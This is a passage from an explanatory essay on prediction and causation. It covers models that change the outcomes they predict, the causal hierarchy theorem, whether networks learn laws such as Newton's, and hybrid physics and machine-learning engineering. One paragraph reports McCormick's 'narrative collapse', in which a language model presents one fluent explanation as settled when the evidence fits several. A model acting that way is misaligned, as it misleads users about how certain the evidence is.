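| **Heart:** high risk, heart attacks | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Low risk, heart attacks | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| AUC of the heart-attack model | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The cancer model causes 20 extra deaths within six months, and its AUC rises because its use has widened the gap between the two groups. The heart model prevents 15 heart attacks, and its AUC falls because the patients it labelled high risk no longer differ much from the others. A hospital that chose models by AUC would therefore keep the cancer model and drop the heart model.

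Another common test is calibration, which compares predicted and actual rates. The cancer model would fail this test, because it predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive and only 20% do. But the heart model would fail too, because it predicts 30 heart attacks and only 15 occur. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model stays perfectly calibrated after doctors start using it, either it didn't change anyone's treatment or the changes didn't affect outcomes. Good calibration both before and after use is therefore a sign that the model is useless for choosing treatments.

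The proofs cover a simplified setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. But the problem doesn't require extreme treatment effects. In simulations across a plausible range, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors already take this risk with some scores. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend randomised trials in which only some doctors have access to the model.

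### Do economic theories transfer better?

Because relations can shift when policy changes, Lucas proposed building models from people's goals and constraints, which a new policy does not change, instead of from their past behaviour. Economists call these structural models. The case for them depends on whether they capture something that stays the same when conditions change.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested this with data from 44 groups of experimental subjects, drawn from 14 papers. The experimenters had asked people how much certain money they considered as good as a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $10. The simplest economic model, expected utility, predicts the answer for a gamble that pays a with probability p and b otherwise as

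certain amount = (p × aᵏ + (1 − p) × bᵏ)^(1/k)

where k is a number fitted to the data. If k is 1, people value a gamble at its average payout, and a lower k means that they dislike risk more. A richer model, cumulative prospect theory, has four adjustable numbers and allows for people who misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The researchers compared these models with two flexible learned ones, a random forest and a method called kernel regression.

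When they fitted and tested the models on the same group of subjects, both learned models beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times. They then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another, for every possible pairing. They divided the error by the smallest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the new group, so a ratio of 1 is about as good as possible.

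| Model | Error within the same group, relative to the random forest | Error in a new group, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

The random forest and prospect theory did equally well in favourable pairings, but the random forest's worst results were much worse. It was sometimes far less accurate than prospect theory and rarely far more accurate. The gap narrowed when the researchers fitted the models to three groups instead of one.

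The learned models had difficulty with unfamiliar gambles rather than unfamiliar people, so flexibility alone doesn't explain their failures. Thirty of the groups came from a single study that offered almost exactly the same gambles in different countries, and on those groups the learned and economic models transferred about equally well. Suppose the only training case is a 50% chance of $10, which people value at $3. A simple decision tree will predict $3 for every gamble. Expected utility fits the same case with a k of about 0.58. For a gamble that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, expected utility then predicts about $10.90. The tree still predicts $3, although nobody would accept less than the $10 they are sure to get.

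This is good evidence that a theory helps when the inputs move outside the training distribution. It is weaker evidence for Lucas's argument, because nobody in these experiments was responding to a new policy or to a prediction. Andrews and colleagues note that their method's main assumption is that the old and new settings come from the same pool of possible settings, and that the periods before and after a policy change probably don't meet it.

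In a case closer to policy, structural models gave better advice about cash transfers in new contexts than black boxes did (Liang 2025, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*). Liang, who was also one of the researchers behind the 44-group test, describes several kinds of choice for which economic models already predict nearly as well as flexible ones, and argues for using machine learning to find what the economic models miss.

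Structural models have a mixed record at forecasting the effects of real policy changes. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden used a structural model of how commuters choose between cars and buses to forecast demand for BART, a new rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area. He predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use it, and 6.2% did, while the official forecast had been 15%. McFadden later attributed some of that accuracy to luck. Parag Pathak and Peng Shi forecast how families would respond when Boston changed which schools they could apply to, then compared the forecasts with the results. For one of the two school grades, a simple rule of thumb did as well as the structural models. Most of the models' errors came from wrong forecasts of who would apply, and the models did better than the rule when given the actual applicants.

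### Refitting and experimenting instead

People who distrust economic theory have a strong argument that they don't need it for short-term forecasts if they refit their models often enough. Lucas accepted this argument for the forecasters of the 1970s, and Google Flu Trends would have been much more accurate if Google had corrected it for its own recent errors. Refitting also brought the traffic service to the right answer.

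Refitting the model doesn't help the cancer patients. If the hospital refits it after the change in treatment, the model will predict that 60% of patients with slow tumours and 20% of those with fast tumours will survive six months. These predictions are accurate and lead to the same treatment decisions, so the next refit will change nothing. The model is performatively stable, but it keeps causing 20 extra deaths for every 200 patients. Because the hospital no longer treats anyone with a fast tumour, its new records don't show that radiotherapy used to help.

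Experiments can do better. The traffic service could announce 30 minutes on some randomly chosen days and 50 on others. With ε = −0.5, the trips would take 45 and 35 minutes respectively. From these results the service could work out the line 60 − 0.5 × θ and announce 40 from then on, without any theory of how drivers choose a route. A randomised trial of the survival model would likewise reveal the harm to the cancer patients.

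A government has a harder problem, because people's response to a policy depends on how long they expect it to last. Suppose a government tests a tax credit's effect on investment for one year, and firms know the trial will end. By Lucas's rough calculation, they would respond about seven times as strongly as to a permanent credit. The trial would correctly measure the effect of a temporary credit, but predicting the effect of a permanent one would still require a theory of how firms plan ahead.

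## Can a model trained to predict discover the causes by itself?

So far, people have had to write causal models themselves, such as theories of how firms plan ahead. Some AI researchers hope that a large enough learned model would find them unaided. Pietsch (2026) recounts in *Words as Difference Makers* that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in 2022 that training a program to predict the next word leads it to discover the hidden rules that generate the text. If that were true of all data, people could train bigger networks instead of writing causal models. But two systems can work differently and still produce exactly the same data.

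### Two systems with identical records

In the first system, X causes Y. X has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and

Y = 0.8 × X + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.36 and is independent of X. In the second system, Y causes X. Y has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and X = 0.8 × Y + noise, where the noise again has a variance of 0.36. All the variables and the noise are normally distributed.

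In the first system, the variance of Y is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1. The same calculation gives X a variance of 1 in the second system. The correlation between X and Y is 0.8 in both. With normal distributions, these numbers determine everything about how X and Y vary together, so nobody could tell from the records which system produced them.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Average Y in cases where X happens to be 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
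| Average Y when someone sets X to 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

In the second system, setting X overrides the rule that tied it to Y and leaves Y unaffected. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall a familiar example from the philosophy of science. If people know the sun's angle, they can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow as easily as the length of the shadow from the height, but the height explains the shadow and not the other way round.

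A network trained to predict Y from X will learn to multiply X by 0.8 in both systems, and its average squared error will approach 0.36 in both. More records would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. A bigger network would not lower the error, because no formula has a smaller average error.

If the noise were spread evenly over a fixed range instead of following a bell curve, a straight line with unrelated noise would fit the data in only one direction. A researcher could then tell which variable was the cause, but only by assuming that causes in this system have straight-line effects and that the noise is unrelated to them.

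### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that the problem is general. They consider systems with a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of possible values, in which causes never run in circles. Let V stand for all the recorded variables together. For every such system M, there is another system M′ with

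P(V) the same in M and M′

P(V | do(X = x)) different in M and M′, for at least one intervention

When some of the variables in M are correlated, M′ can be a system in which one hidden variable determines all the recorded variables. M′ produces the same records as M, but none of its recorded variables affects any other.

Two variables can also be unrelated in the records even though one affects the other. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a system that amounts to four equally common kinds of patient.

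| Kind of patient | In the records | If doctors treat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A | treated, doesn't recover | doesn't recover |
| B | untreated, doesn't recover | recovers |
| C | untreated, recovers | recovers |
| D | treated, recovers | recovers |

A treatment can help patients even when their recovery rates suggest it is useless. For example, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones might recover, even though three quarters of all patients would recover if doctors treated everyone.

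The full theorem covers all three of Pearl's levels and states that data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next. There are rare exceptions between doing and imagining. For example, if Y simply copies X and X is a coin flip, experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question. "Almost never" means that if someone drew a system at random, from any smooth distribution over the possible systems, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero, just as a dart has no chance of landing on one exact point. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sums this up as correlation never implying causation "absent assumptions".

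Bareinboim and colleagues note that, because of the theorem, neither more computation nor more data will help a model that has only passive records and no assumptions. But they also stress that causal inference is still possible, because people can add assumptions. The correction for severity in the imaginary hospital worked because we assumed that severity was the only confounder.

### Bad air and pea plants

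McCormick (2026), in *Position*, applies this reasoning to scientists who use machine learning to look for mechanisms. These scientists rarely record causes directly and instead record proxies, which are measurements that tend to vary with the causes. Many mechanisms can produce the same proxies. Measuring more variables can make the mechanisms harder to tell apart, because with thousands of variables the data cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations, and mechanisms that fit the data equally well may make different predictions for all the other combinations.

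In the nineteenth century, many people believed that bad air caused epidemics. Foul smells, swamps and poor drainage did predict disease, and cleaning up cities often improved health. A program trained on records of these conditions and outbreaks would have forecast disease well. But germ theory fit the same records, because the sewage that smelled also carried microbes. To tell the two theories apart, scientists needed new kinds of evidence, such as comparisons between people who drank from different water sources during cholera outbreaks.

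McCormick also simulated Gregor Mendel's pea plant crosses. When two hybrid plants are crossed, Mendel's rules predict 9 round yellow peas for every 3 round green, 3 wrinkled yellow and 1 wrinkled green. A false mechanism that ignores the parents predicts the same ratio. It flips two weighted coins for each pea, one that makes it round with a probability of 3/4 and one that makes it yellow with a probability of 3/4, so the probability of both is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. But when a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's rules predict equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1.

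McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on the offspring of hybrids only, then used them to predict the results of that second cross. Even networks that did about equally well on held-out data gave different answers. On average, the four probabilities from each network differed from the group's average by a total of 0.095. This fell to 0.029 for a second set of networks, whose training data also included several labelled kinds of cross. The test was easy, because the second set had trained on examples of the cross they had to predict. But it does show why the kind of data matters more than the amount, since a million more offspring of hybrids would still have fit both mechanisms.

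McCormick accepts the reply that scaling up will eventually select the true mechanism, but only if the extra data come from new conditions or interventions, or from measurements closer to the causes. More data of the same kind can't help. If two mechanisms fit the records but imply different answers to a question, any rule for picking one answer will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Preferring the simplest mechanism is also an assumption, and it can't decide between the two systems in the example of X and Y, which are equally simple.

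### What a program must know to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, assumed that a program already makes good decisions after its environment changes, and worked out what it must have learned. The program, which they call an agent, receives some information, makes a decision, and gets a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment.

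Suppose an agent in one of the two systems can take a bet that costs $0.40 and pays Y dollars (or costs more, if Y is negative). Someone tells the agent that X will be set to 2 with probability q, and to 0 otherwise. If X causes Y, the average of Y is 1.6 × q, so a good agent takes the bet whenever q is above 0.25. If Y causes X, the average of Y is 0 whatever happens to X, so a good agent never takes the bet. An observer can raise q in small steps and note when the agent starts to bet. If it starts at 0.25, the observer learns that X affects Y and how strongly, since 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6, without looking inside the agent or measuring Y.

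Richens and Everitt proved that this approach works for systems with many variables. An observer who knows the best decisions under all such changes can reconstruct which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, for everything that affects the payoff. If the agent's payoff falls slightly short of the best possible, the reconstruction's errors are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak influences. They also proved the reverse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any of these changes.

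The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable, including those it can't observe, and with random mixtures of interventions. Its decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers a doctor making a diagnosis but not one choosing a treatment. The theorem also leaves out a few finely balanced systems, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average. Richens and Everitt expect that agents with narrower abilities would reveal less complete causal knowledge, and that the theorem could be extended to decisions that affect the environment.

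None of this conflicts with the causal hierarchy theorem. An agent that decides well under interventions already has information about their effects, and the theorem only rules out getting that information from passive records without assumptions. Richens and Everitt likewise conclude that if the training data don't reveal the causal structure, no training method can produce an agent that copes with all these changes. An agent trained only on records of X and Y would have to guess whether to take the bet.

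### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent always knows which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of up to n smaller goals, and for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

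From the choices of such an agent, an observer can estimate each of the probabilities P with an error of at most

√( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 50% and goals with 51 steps, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent always does as well as possible. If it succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.14. So even a mediocre agent must know a lot about its environment if it can handle long sequences of tasks.

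To extract this knowledge, the observer offers the agent choices between goals that can't both be met. Suppose a robot will push a door 100 times and must first choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most 30 times or more than 30 times. It should choose the first goal only if the door opens on fewer than about 30% of pushes. The observer estimates the probability that the door opens by changing this threshold until the robot's choice switches.

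An agent whose goals all end after one action doesn't need a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues showed that even when such an agent is perfect, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities of what follows each action.

They also tested the method on simulated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a small average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The agents learned about cause and effect from records of random actions, which are a randomised experiment, much as the climate emulator learned about it from random CO₂ levels.

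An agent of this kind still doesn't need a complete causal model. If X and Y change at the same time, it can plan well without knowing which influences the other, as long as nobody else interferes with them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

### Relations that hold in several environments

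Researchers who can't run experiments may still have data from several places or periods, and if the conditions differed, these data can show which variable causes the other. Suppose the variance of X is 1 in one environment and 4 in another. The table shows the slope of the best straight line for predicting each variable from the other.

| | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
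| X causes Y: predicting Y from X | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X causes Y: predicting X from Y | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Y causes X: predicting Y from X | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Y causes X: predicting X from Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In both systems, the slope that stays the same is the one for predicting the effect from the cause. This holds as long as the change between environments didn't also alter how the cause influences the effect.

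In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned this principle into a method for training neural networks, called invariant risk minimization. It looks for features whose relation to the right answer is the same in every environment. They tested it on images of handwritten digits that a network had to sort into two groups. The digit's shape indicated the right group 75% of the time. Its colour indicated the right group 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test. An ordinary network relied on colour and got 17% of the test images right, while the new method got 67%.

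The advantage largely disappeared on more realistic images. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the method's four inventors, tested it and other methods for handling new environments on seven image collections. No method beat careful ordinary training by more than about one percentage point. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that even in a simple class of systems, the method can rely on misleading features unless there are more environments than such features.

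A relation can also be stable without being causal. If a hundred hospitals all give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, patients who take it will die more often than those who don't in every hospital. Only a hospital with a different policy would expose the confounder. The variables may also be unknown. Posner and colleagues point out that the usual methods for finding causes start from a list of variables already defined by somebody. Raw images and DNA sequences come with no such list, and working out what the variables should be is a large part of the scientific work.

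### Orbits without gravity

Training may not find a law even when the data contain enough information to find it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict planetary orbits, as Kepler had done with his ellipses, and checked whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity.

Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million sequences, each of up to ten planets orbiting a star. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

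Vafa and colleagues next trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest badly. They then repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits, to summarise the network's answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

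A small planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from the positions alone, which could have made the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true forces for each test orbit, leaving distance as the only unknown that mattered. A method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its formula was wrong too.

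Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. Networks trained to predict legal moves usually got them right. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. A network can predict the next move without telling two such boards apart, so training doesn't reward it for learning the difference.

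Other evidence from Othello is more favourable. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside a similar network. When Li's team altered that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Such a network may therefore use a representation of the board to predict moves without relying on it for new tasks.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the planet experiment failed largely because of the network's design. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. The trained network never fully recovered which positions were close together, so it couldn't learn a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the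 coordinates instead, but small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding noise to the training inputs.

The network still didn't learn about forces until they restricted its input to the two latest positions. The reason lies in how motion works over a short time step:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

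The first two terms continue the planet's present motion, and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that receives only two positions can't trace the whole ellipse, so it has to calculate the acceleration. The table shows how well a linear formula could recover each quantity from inside the network, where 1 is perfect.

| Positions in the input | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
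|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so someone who chose between the two by their error would have picked the one that resembled Kepler. Liu and colleagues got the other network by choosing an input of two positions, because they knew that Newton's equations need only a position and a velocity.

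The simulation was also simpler than the original, with the same star mass and time step throughout. Liu and colleagues used a formula to read the force out of the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether their network could apply the force to a new task. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newton-like network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. They also acknowledge that their method requires people to know in advance which quantity to look for, which would be a serious obstacle to finding an undiscovered law.

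### What language models inherit

Language models learn from text in which people describe causes. Textbooks explain that smoking causes lung cancer, and journals report the results of thousands of randomised trials. A model that learns to predict this text also learns the results of interventions second-hand, so the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't prevent it from answering causal questions correctly.

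In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested language models on pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, picked the right cause for 97% of the pairs, about 13 percentage points better than earlier methods. Those methods analysed the measurements, while GPT-4 received only the names of the variables, so it would have had no basis for an answer if they had been called X and Y. The pairs had also been public for years, so it may have seen some of the answers. Richens and Everitt note that researchers disagree about whether such results show real causal reasoning. Whether they do hardly matters for questions that people have already answered, but it matters a great deal for new ones, such as the effect of a drug that nobody has tested.

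Pietsch argues that language models do more than repeat causal claims. Experimenters change one circumstance at a time and see whether the result changes. Pietsch thinks training on huge amounts of varied text works similarly, because the network learns which words make a difference to the next word and which don't. This is a plausible account of how a network learns the structure of text, but the variation comes from what people chose to write. Pietsch adds that the structure reflects the world only if the training texts are well chosen. For example, a model trained only on medical books from 1830 could learn to predict their text very well, but it would give bad air as the cause of cholera.

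McCormick warns about a different weakness, narrative collapse. When the evidence fits several mechanisms, a language model may present one fluent explanation as settled, then elaborate on it when people ask further questions. Scientists do this too, but a program can do it far faster and more often. McCormick doesn't measure how common the problem is, leaving that to future tests because it will vary with the model and the question. A good test would check whether the answer keeps incompatible explanations apart and proposes an observation that would decide between them, rather than just listing possible factors.

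Networks trained on scientific data instead of text have no written explanations to draw on. Posner and colleagues review attempts to find scientific concepts inside them. In networks trained on protein sequences, researchers found features that match known binding sites. In Geneformer and scGPT, two of the cell models that failed to beat simple rules at predicting the effects of altered genes, they found patterns of genes that are active together, but not which genes control which. Posner and colleagues conclude that people can't count on extracting mechanisms from a network after training, and that the training has to encourage the network to learn them.

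A language model that can run experiments is in a better position, because it can collect information that nobody has written down. It would need very few experiments to tell the two systems apart. If it set X to 2 ten times, the average value of Y would usually be within 0.2 of 1.6 if X causes Y, and within about 0.3 of 0 if Y causes X.

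## How do engineers combine equations with learned models?

People worked out the main equations for bridges, aircraft and pipes long ago, so engineers rarely need a program to discover causes from scratch. But solving those equations can take a large computer days, and the equations often leave out effects such as turbulence or wear. Engineers use learned models to get solutions faster, to account for the missing effects and sometimes to find new equations.

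### What engineering asks of a model

An engineer often has to make predictions about something nobody has built or tried. Suppose a wind tunnel measures the drag on an aircraft's instrument pod as 50 newtons (N) at 10 metres per second and 200 N at 20. The aircraft will fly at 40. A straight line through the two measurements is

drag = 15 × v − 100

which gives 500 N at 40 m/s. Physics suggests a different formula. At twice the speed, the pod meets twice as much air every second and has to push it aside twice as fast, so the drag is four times as great:

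drag = 0.5 × v²

This gives 800 N. Both formulas fit the measurements perfectly. Aircraft designers usually make parts strong enough for 1.5 times the largest load they expect, so a bracket designed from the straight line would hold only 750 N and break under the 800 N load. The safety margin allows for weak metal or a rough landing, but here it is too small to make up for the wrong formula.

The law can fail too, because it holds only while the air flows around the pod in the same pattern. Above a certain speed, the thin layer of air next to a smooth ball becomes turbulent and clings to the surface longer, which more than halves the 0.5 in a formula like this. If something similar reduced the pod's 0.5 to 0.2, the drag at 40 m/s would be 320 N, and the straight line's prediction would be closer than the law's. Engineers can use the speed, the object's size and the air's viscosity to estimate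 when the pattern is likely to change, so they know which speeds to test.

A formula with physical parts also helps engineers diagnose faults. Suppose the formula predicts a drag of 50 N at 10 m/s and 200 N at 20 m/s. If the readings in service are 60 N and 240 N, drag is a fifth too high at both speeds, so the pod's shape may have changed, perhaps because of ice. If the readings are 90 N and 240 N, both are 40 N too high, and a faulty sensor is more likely.

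Finally, a regulator may want evidence that a prediction is reliable. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard equation solvers by default when a design needs certification. Some of these solvers can estimate their own error, but neural networks generally can't.

### Replacing a slow simulation

The simplest combination is an emulator, like the climate emulators in an earlier section:

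emulator(design) ≈ simulation(design)

It is useful when engineers need thousands of simulations, for example to search for the best shape of a wing. But they have to run the slow simulation many times to train the emulator, then pay for the training. Huang and colleagues calculate how many questions an engineer must ask before the emulator saves any time:

break-even number = (time to make the training data + time to train) / (time saved per question)

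In one test on water seeping through rock, a solver took 8.9 milliseconds per question on a grid of 64 × 64 points, and a type of network called a Fourier neural operator took 0.68. The network's typical error was under 1%. Making 1,000 training examples took about 9 seconds and training took about 245, so the network saved time overall only after roughly 254 / 0.0082, or 31,000, questions.

A finer grid favoured the solver, even though it slowed the solver down so much. The network's error depended mostly on the number of training examples, so the solver could match its accuracy on a coarse grid, while the network became slower. On a 512 × 512 grid the break-even number rose to about 920,000, and with 500 training examples or fewer the network never broke even. The network also had a hardware advantage, since it ran on a graphics processor and the solver ran on a single processor core.

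The network did have an advantage over an older kind of emulator, which builds each new solution by mixing patterns from stored ones. For this rock problem, the older method needed 125 to 335 patterns to match the network, and each answer took at least a twentieth of the solver's time. The older method works much better when solutions depend smoothly on a few design choices, and in those cases it can also guarantee a limit on its error.

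Developers of learned models tend to advertise the time per prediction, which leaves out the time spent generating data and training. In the original paper on Fourier neural operators, the network computed a fluid flow in 0.005 seconds, 440 times as fast as a solver that took 2.2 seconds. The paper's main application needed 30,000 flows. Generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours, and the solver would have taken about 18 hours for the whole job, so the network was about 1.5 times as fast overall.

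### Weak baselines

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid motion and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two had similar or mixed results. They judged that 60 of the 76 papers claiming an improvement (79%) had used a weak baseline, two may have done so, and 14 had made a fair comparison.

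Many papers compared a fast, rough network with a solver set to much higher accuracy. Any solver runs faster and less accurately on a coarser grid, so the same kind of comparison could show a solver to be hundreds of times faster on a coarse grid than on a fine one. Other papers compared the network with a slow numerical method when a much better one existed. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method beat the network in seven. The table shows four of the ten.

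| Learned method | Original result | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Network for a substance drifting in a current | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned parts in a two-dimensional flow solver | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Learned formulas for rates of change | 4–8 times fewer grid values | 2–4 times fewer |

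Negative results are also scarce. In a random sample of abstracts that reported results, 220 of 232 mentioned only successes, and none mentioned only failures. The review excluded weather and climate models, so it doesn't undermine the learned forecasts that beat ECMWF's model, a strong baseline.

Researchers now have better tools for fair comparisons, but it isn't clear that the habit has changed, because Huang and colleagues still treat the 2024 count as the most direct evidence. They found that none of the main public test collections combines strong standard solvers, the older kind of emulator and tests outside the training conditions. Which model performs better can depend on the collection. The Fourier neural operator beat a rival network, U-Net, on all 11 tasks in one collection, but on only 43% of the tasks in a second and 20% in a third. When Huang and colleagues reran a different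 published network with its original code, its squared errors on every nontrivial test were 1.8 to 40 times as large as reported.

### Learning what the equation misses

Instead of replacing the physics, a learned model can correct it:

y = physics(x) + f(x)

Suppose more careful measurements of the pod give 52 N and 204 N. The law accounts for 50 N and 200 N, so f only has to supply 2 N and 4 N. A straight line for f gives 8 N at 40 m/s, which added to the law's 800 N makes 808 N. If the true correction there were 24 N, the total would be off by only about 2%, because the law supplies nearly all of the force.

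In 2021 Leonard Bauersfeld and colleagues used this approach for a small four-rotor drone flying at up to 65 km/h, where textbook formulas for the rotors become inaccurate. Adding a network that predicted the remaining forces halved the prediction error compared with existing models.

The correction can't fix errors in the law that didn't appear in its training data. If the airflow changes pattern and the drag falls to 320 N, the combined model still predicts about 808 N, because f learned only from speeds at which the law held. A flexible f can also learn part of the drag that the law should account for. If an engineer fits the drag coefficient and f at the same time, 0.4 × v² plus a learned 0.1 × v² matches the data as well as 0.5 × v² alone. The predictions are the same, but the engineer can no longer tell from the coefficient whether there is ice on the pod.

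### A network inside the solver

Google's NeuralGCM puts the learned part inside a weather and climate model. It solves the equations for the large-scale motion of the air and replaces the hand-tuned formulas for clouds, radiation and turbulence with a network:

rate of change = equations(whole atmosphere) + network(one column of air)

For each column of air, the network receives quantities such as temperature, humidity, sunlight and the temperature of the sea below, and estimates how processes too small for the grid to represent will change that column.

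Earlier developers trained such networks separately and then inserted them into a model, which often made the simulation drift or crash. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, wrote the equation solver so that a computer can calculate how a small change in any network parameter would alter a forecast several days later. This let them train the network together with the equations by running the whole model forward, at first for six simulated hours and eventually for up to five days, and comparing the result with the ERA5 reanalysis.

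With this method, developers can also train a model on any data that its output can be compared with. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes a version trained on satellite measurements of rain, which ERA5 simulates poorly. In *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, Hoyer, Kochkov and colleagues (2026) report that this approach is stable in simulations lasting decades.

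NeuralGCM's ensemble, with a grid spacing of about 140 km, had lower errors than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for almost all variables up to 15 days ahead. NeuralGCM's errors showed no clear upward trend in the five years after its training data ended, while those of the fully learned GraphCast grew. NeuralGCM also simulated 83 tropical cyclones in a year that had 86. *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (Graham and Hoyer, 2025) reports that 38 million Indian farmers received monsoon-onset forecasts based partly on NeuralGCM in 2025. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, researchers had tested seven models on nearly 60 past monsoon seasons. NeuralGCM and ECMWF's learned model AIFS did best, so the built-in equations were not essential for this task.

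The equations don't guarantee stability. Of 37 simulations meant to cover 40 years, 22 reached the end. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) notes that users hold the average surface pressure fixed to keep the model stable, and that the model receives no information about greenhouse gases.

In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested NeuralGCM in a warmer climate by raising the sea temperature by 2 °C and 4 °C and comparing the results with those of physics-based models.

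| Response per 1 °C of sea warming | Physics-based models, sea 4 °C warmer | NeuralGCM, 2 °C warmer | NeuralGCM, 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of air near the ground | 1.05 °C | 0.97 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Increase in rainfall | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

These averages are reasonable, apart from the weak warming at 4 °C, which Chen and colleagues expected because the model lacks land feedbacks. Higher in the atmosphere, NeuralGCM cooled the air above the tropics far too much. In the historical records, the stratosphere cooled while the sea warmed, mainly because carbon dioxide increased and ozone declined. The network had neither as an input, so it probably learned to associate a warmer sea with a colder stratosphere. NeuralGCM also moved the main westerly winds of the southern hemisphere towards the equator, whereas the physics-based models move them towards the pole. The learned part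 can therefore introduce confounding into a model whose equations are correct.

One remedy, which requires understanding the physics, is to choose inputs that will stay within the range of the training data. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) tests using relative humidity instead of the amount of water in the air as an input to a learned storm formula. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the amount of water will exceed anything in today's records, while relative humidity will remain mostly between 0 and 100%.

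Huang and colleagues judge that learned parts and corrections inside a solver have the strongest evidence of any hybrid method. But the two main studies they cite for speed are the last two in the table of stronger baselines, where one study's advantage disappeared and the other's halved. The weather results support their judgment better.

### Equations as a penalty

A physics-informed neural network has the equation in its training loss. Suppose the network's output is the speed v of a falling ball at time t. Using the equation from the first section, training minimises

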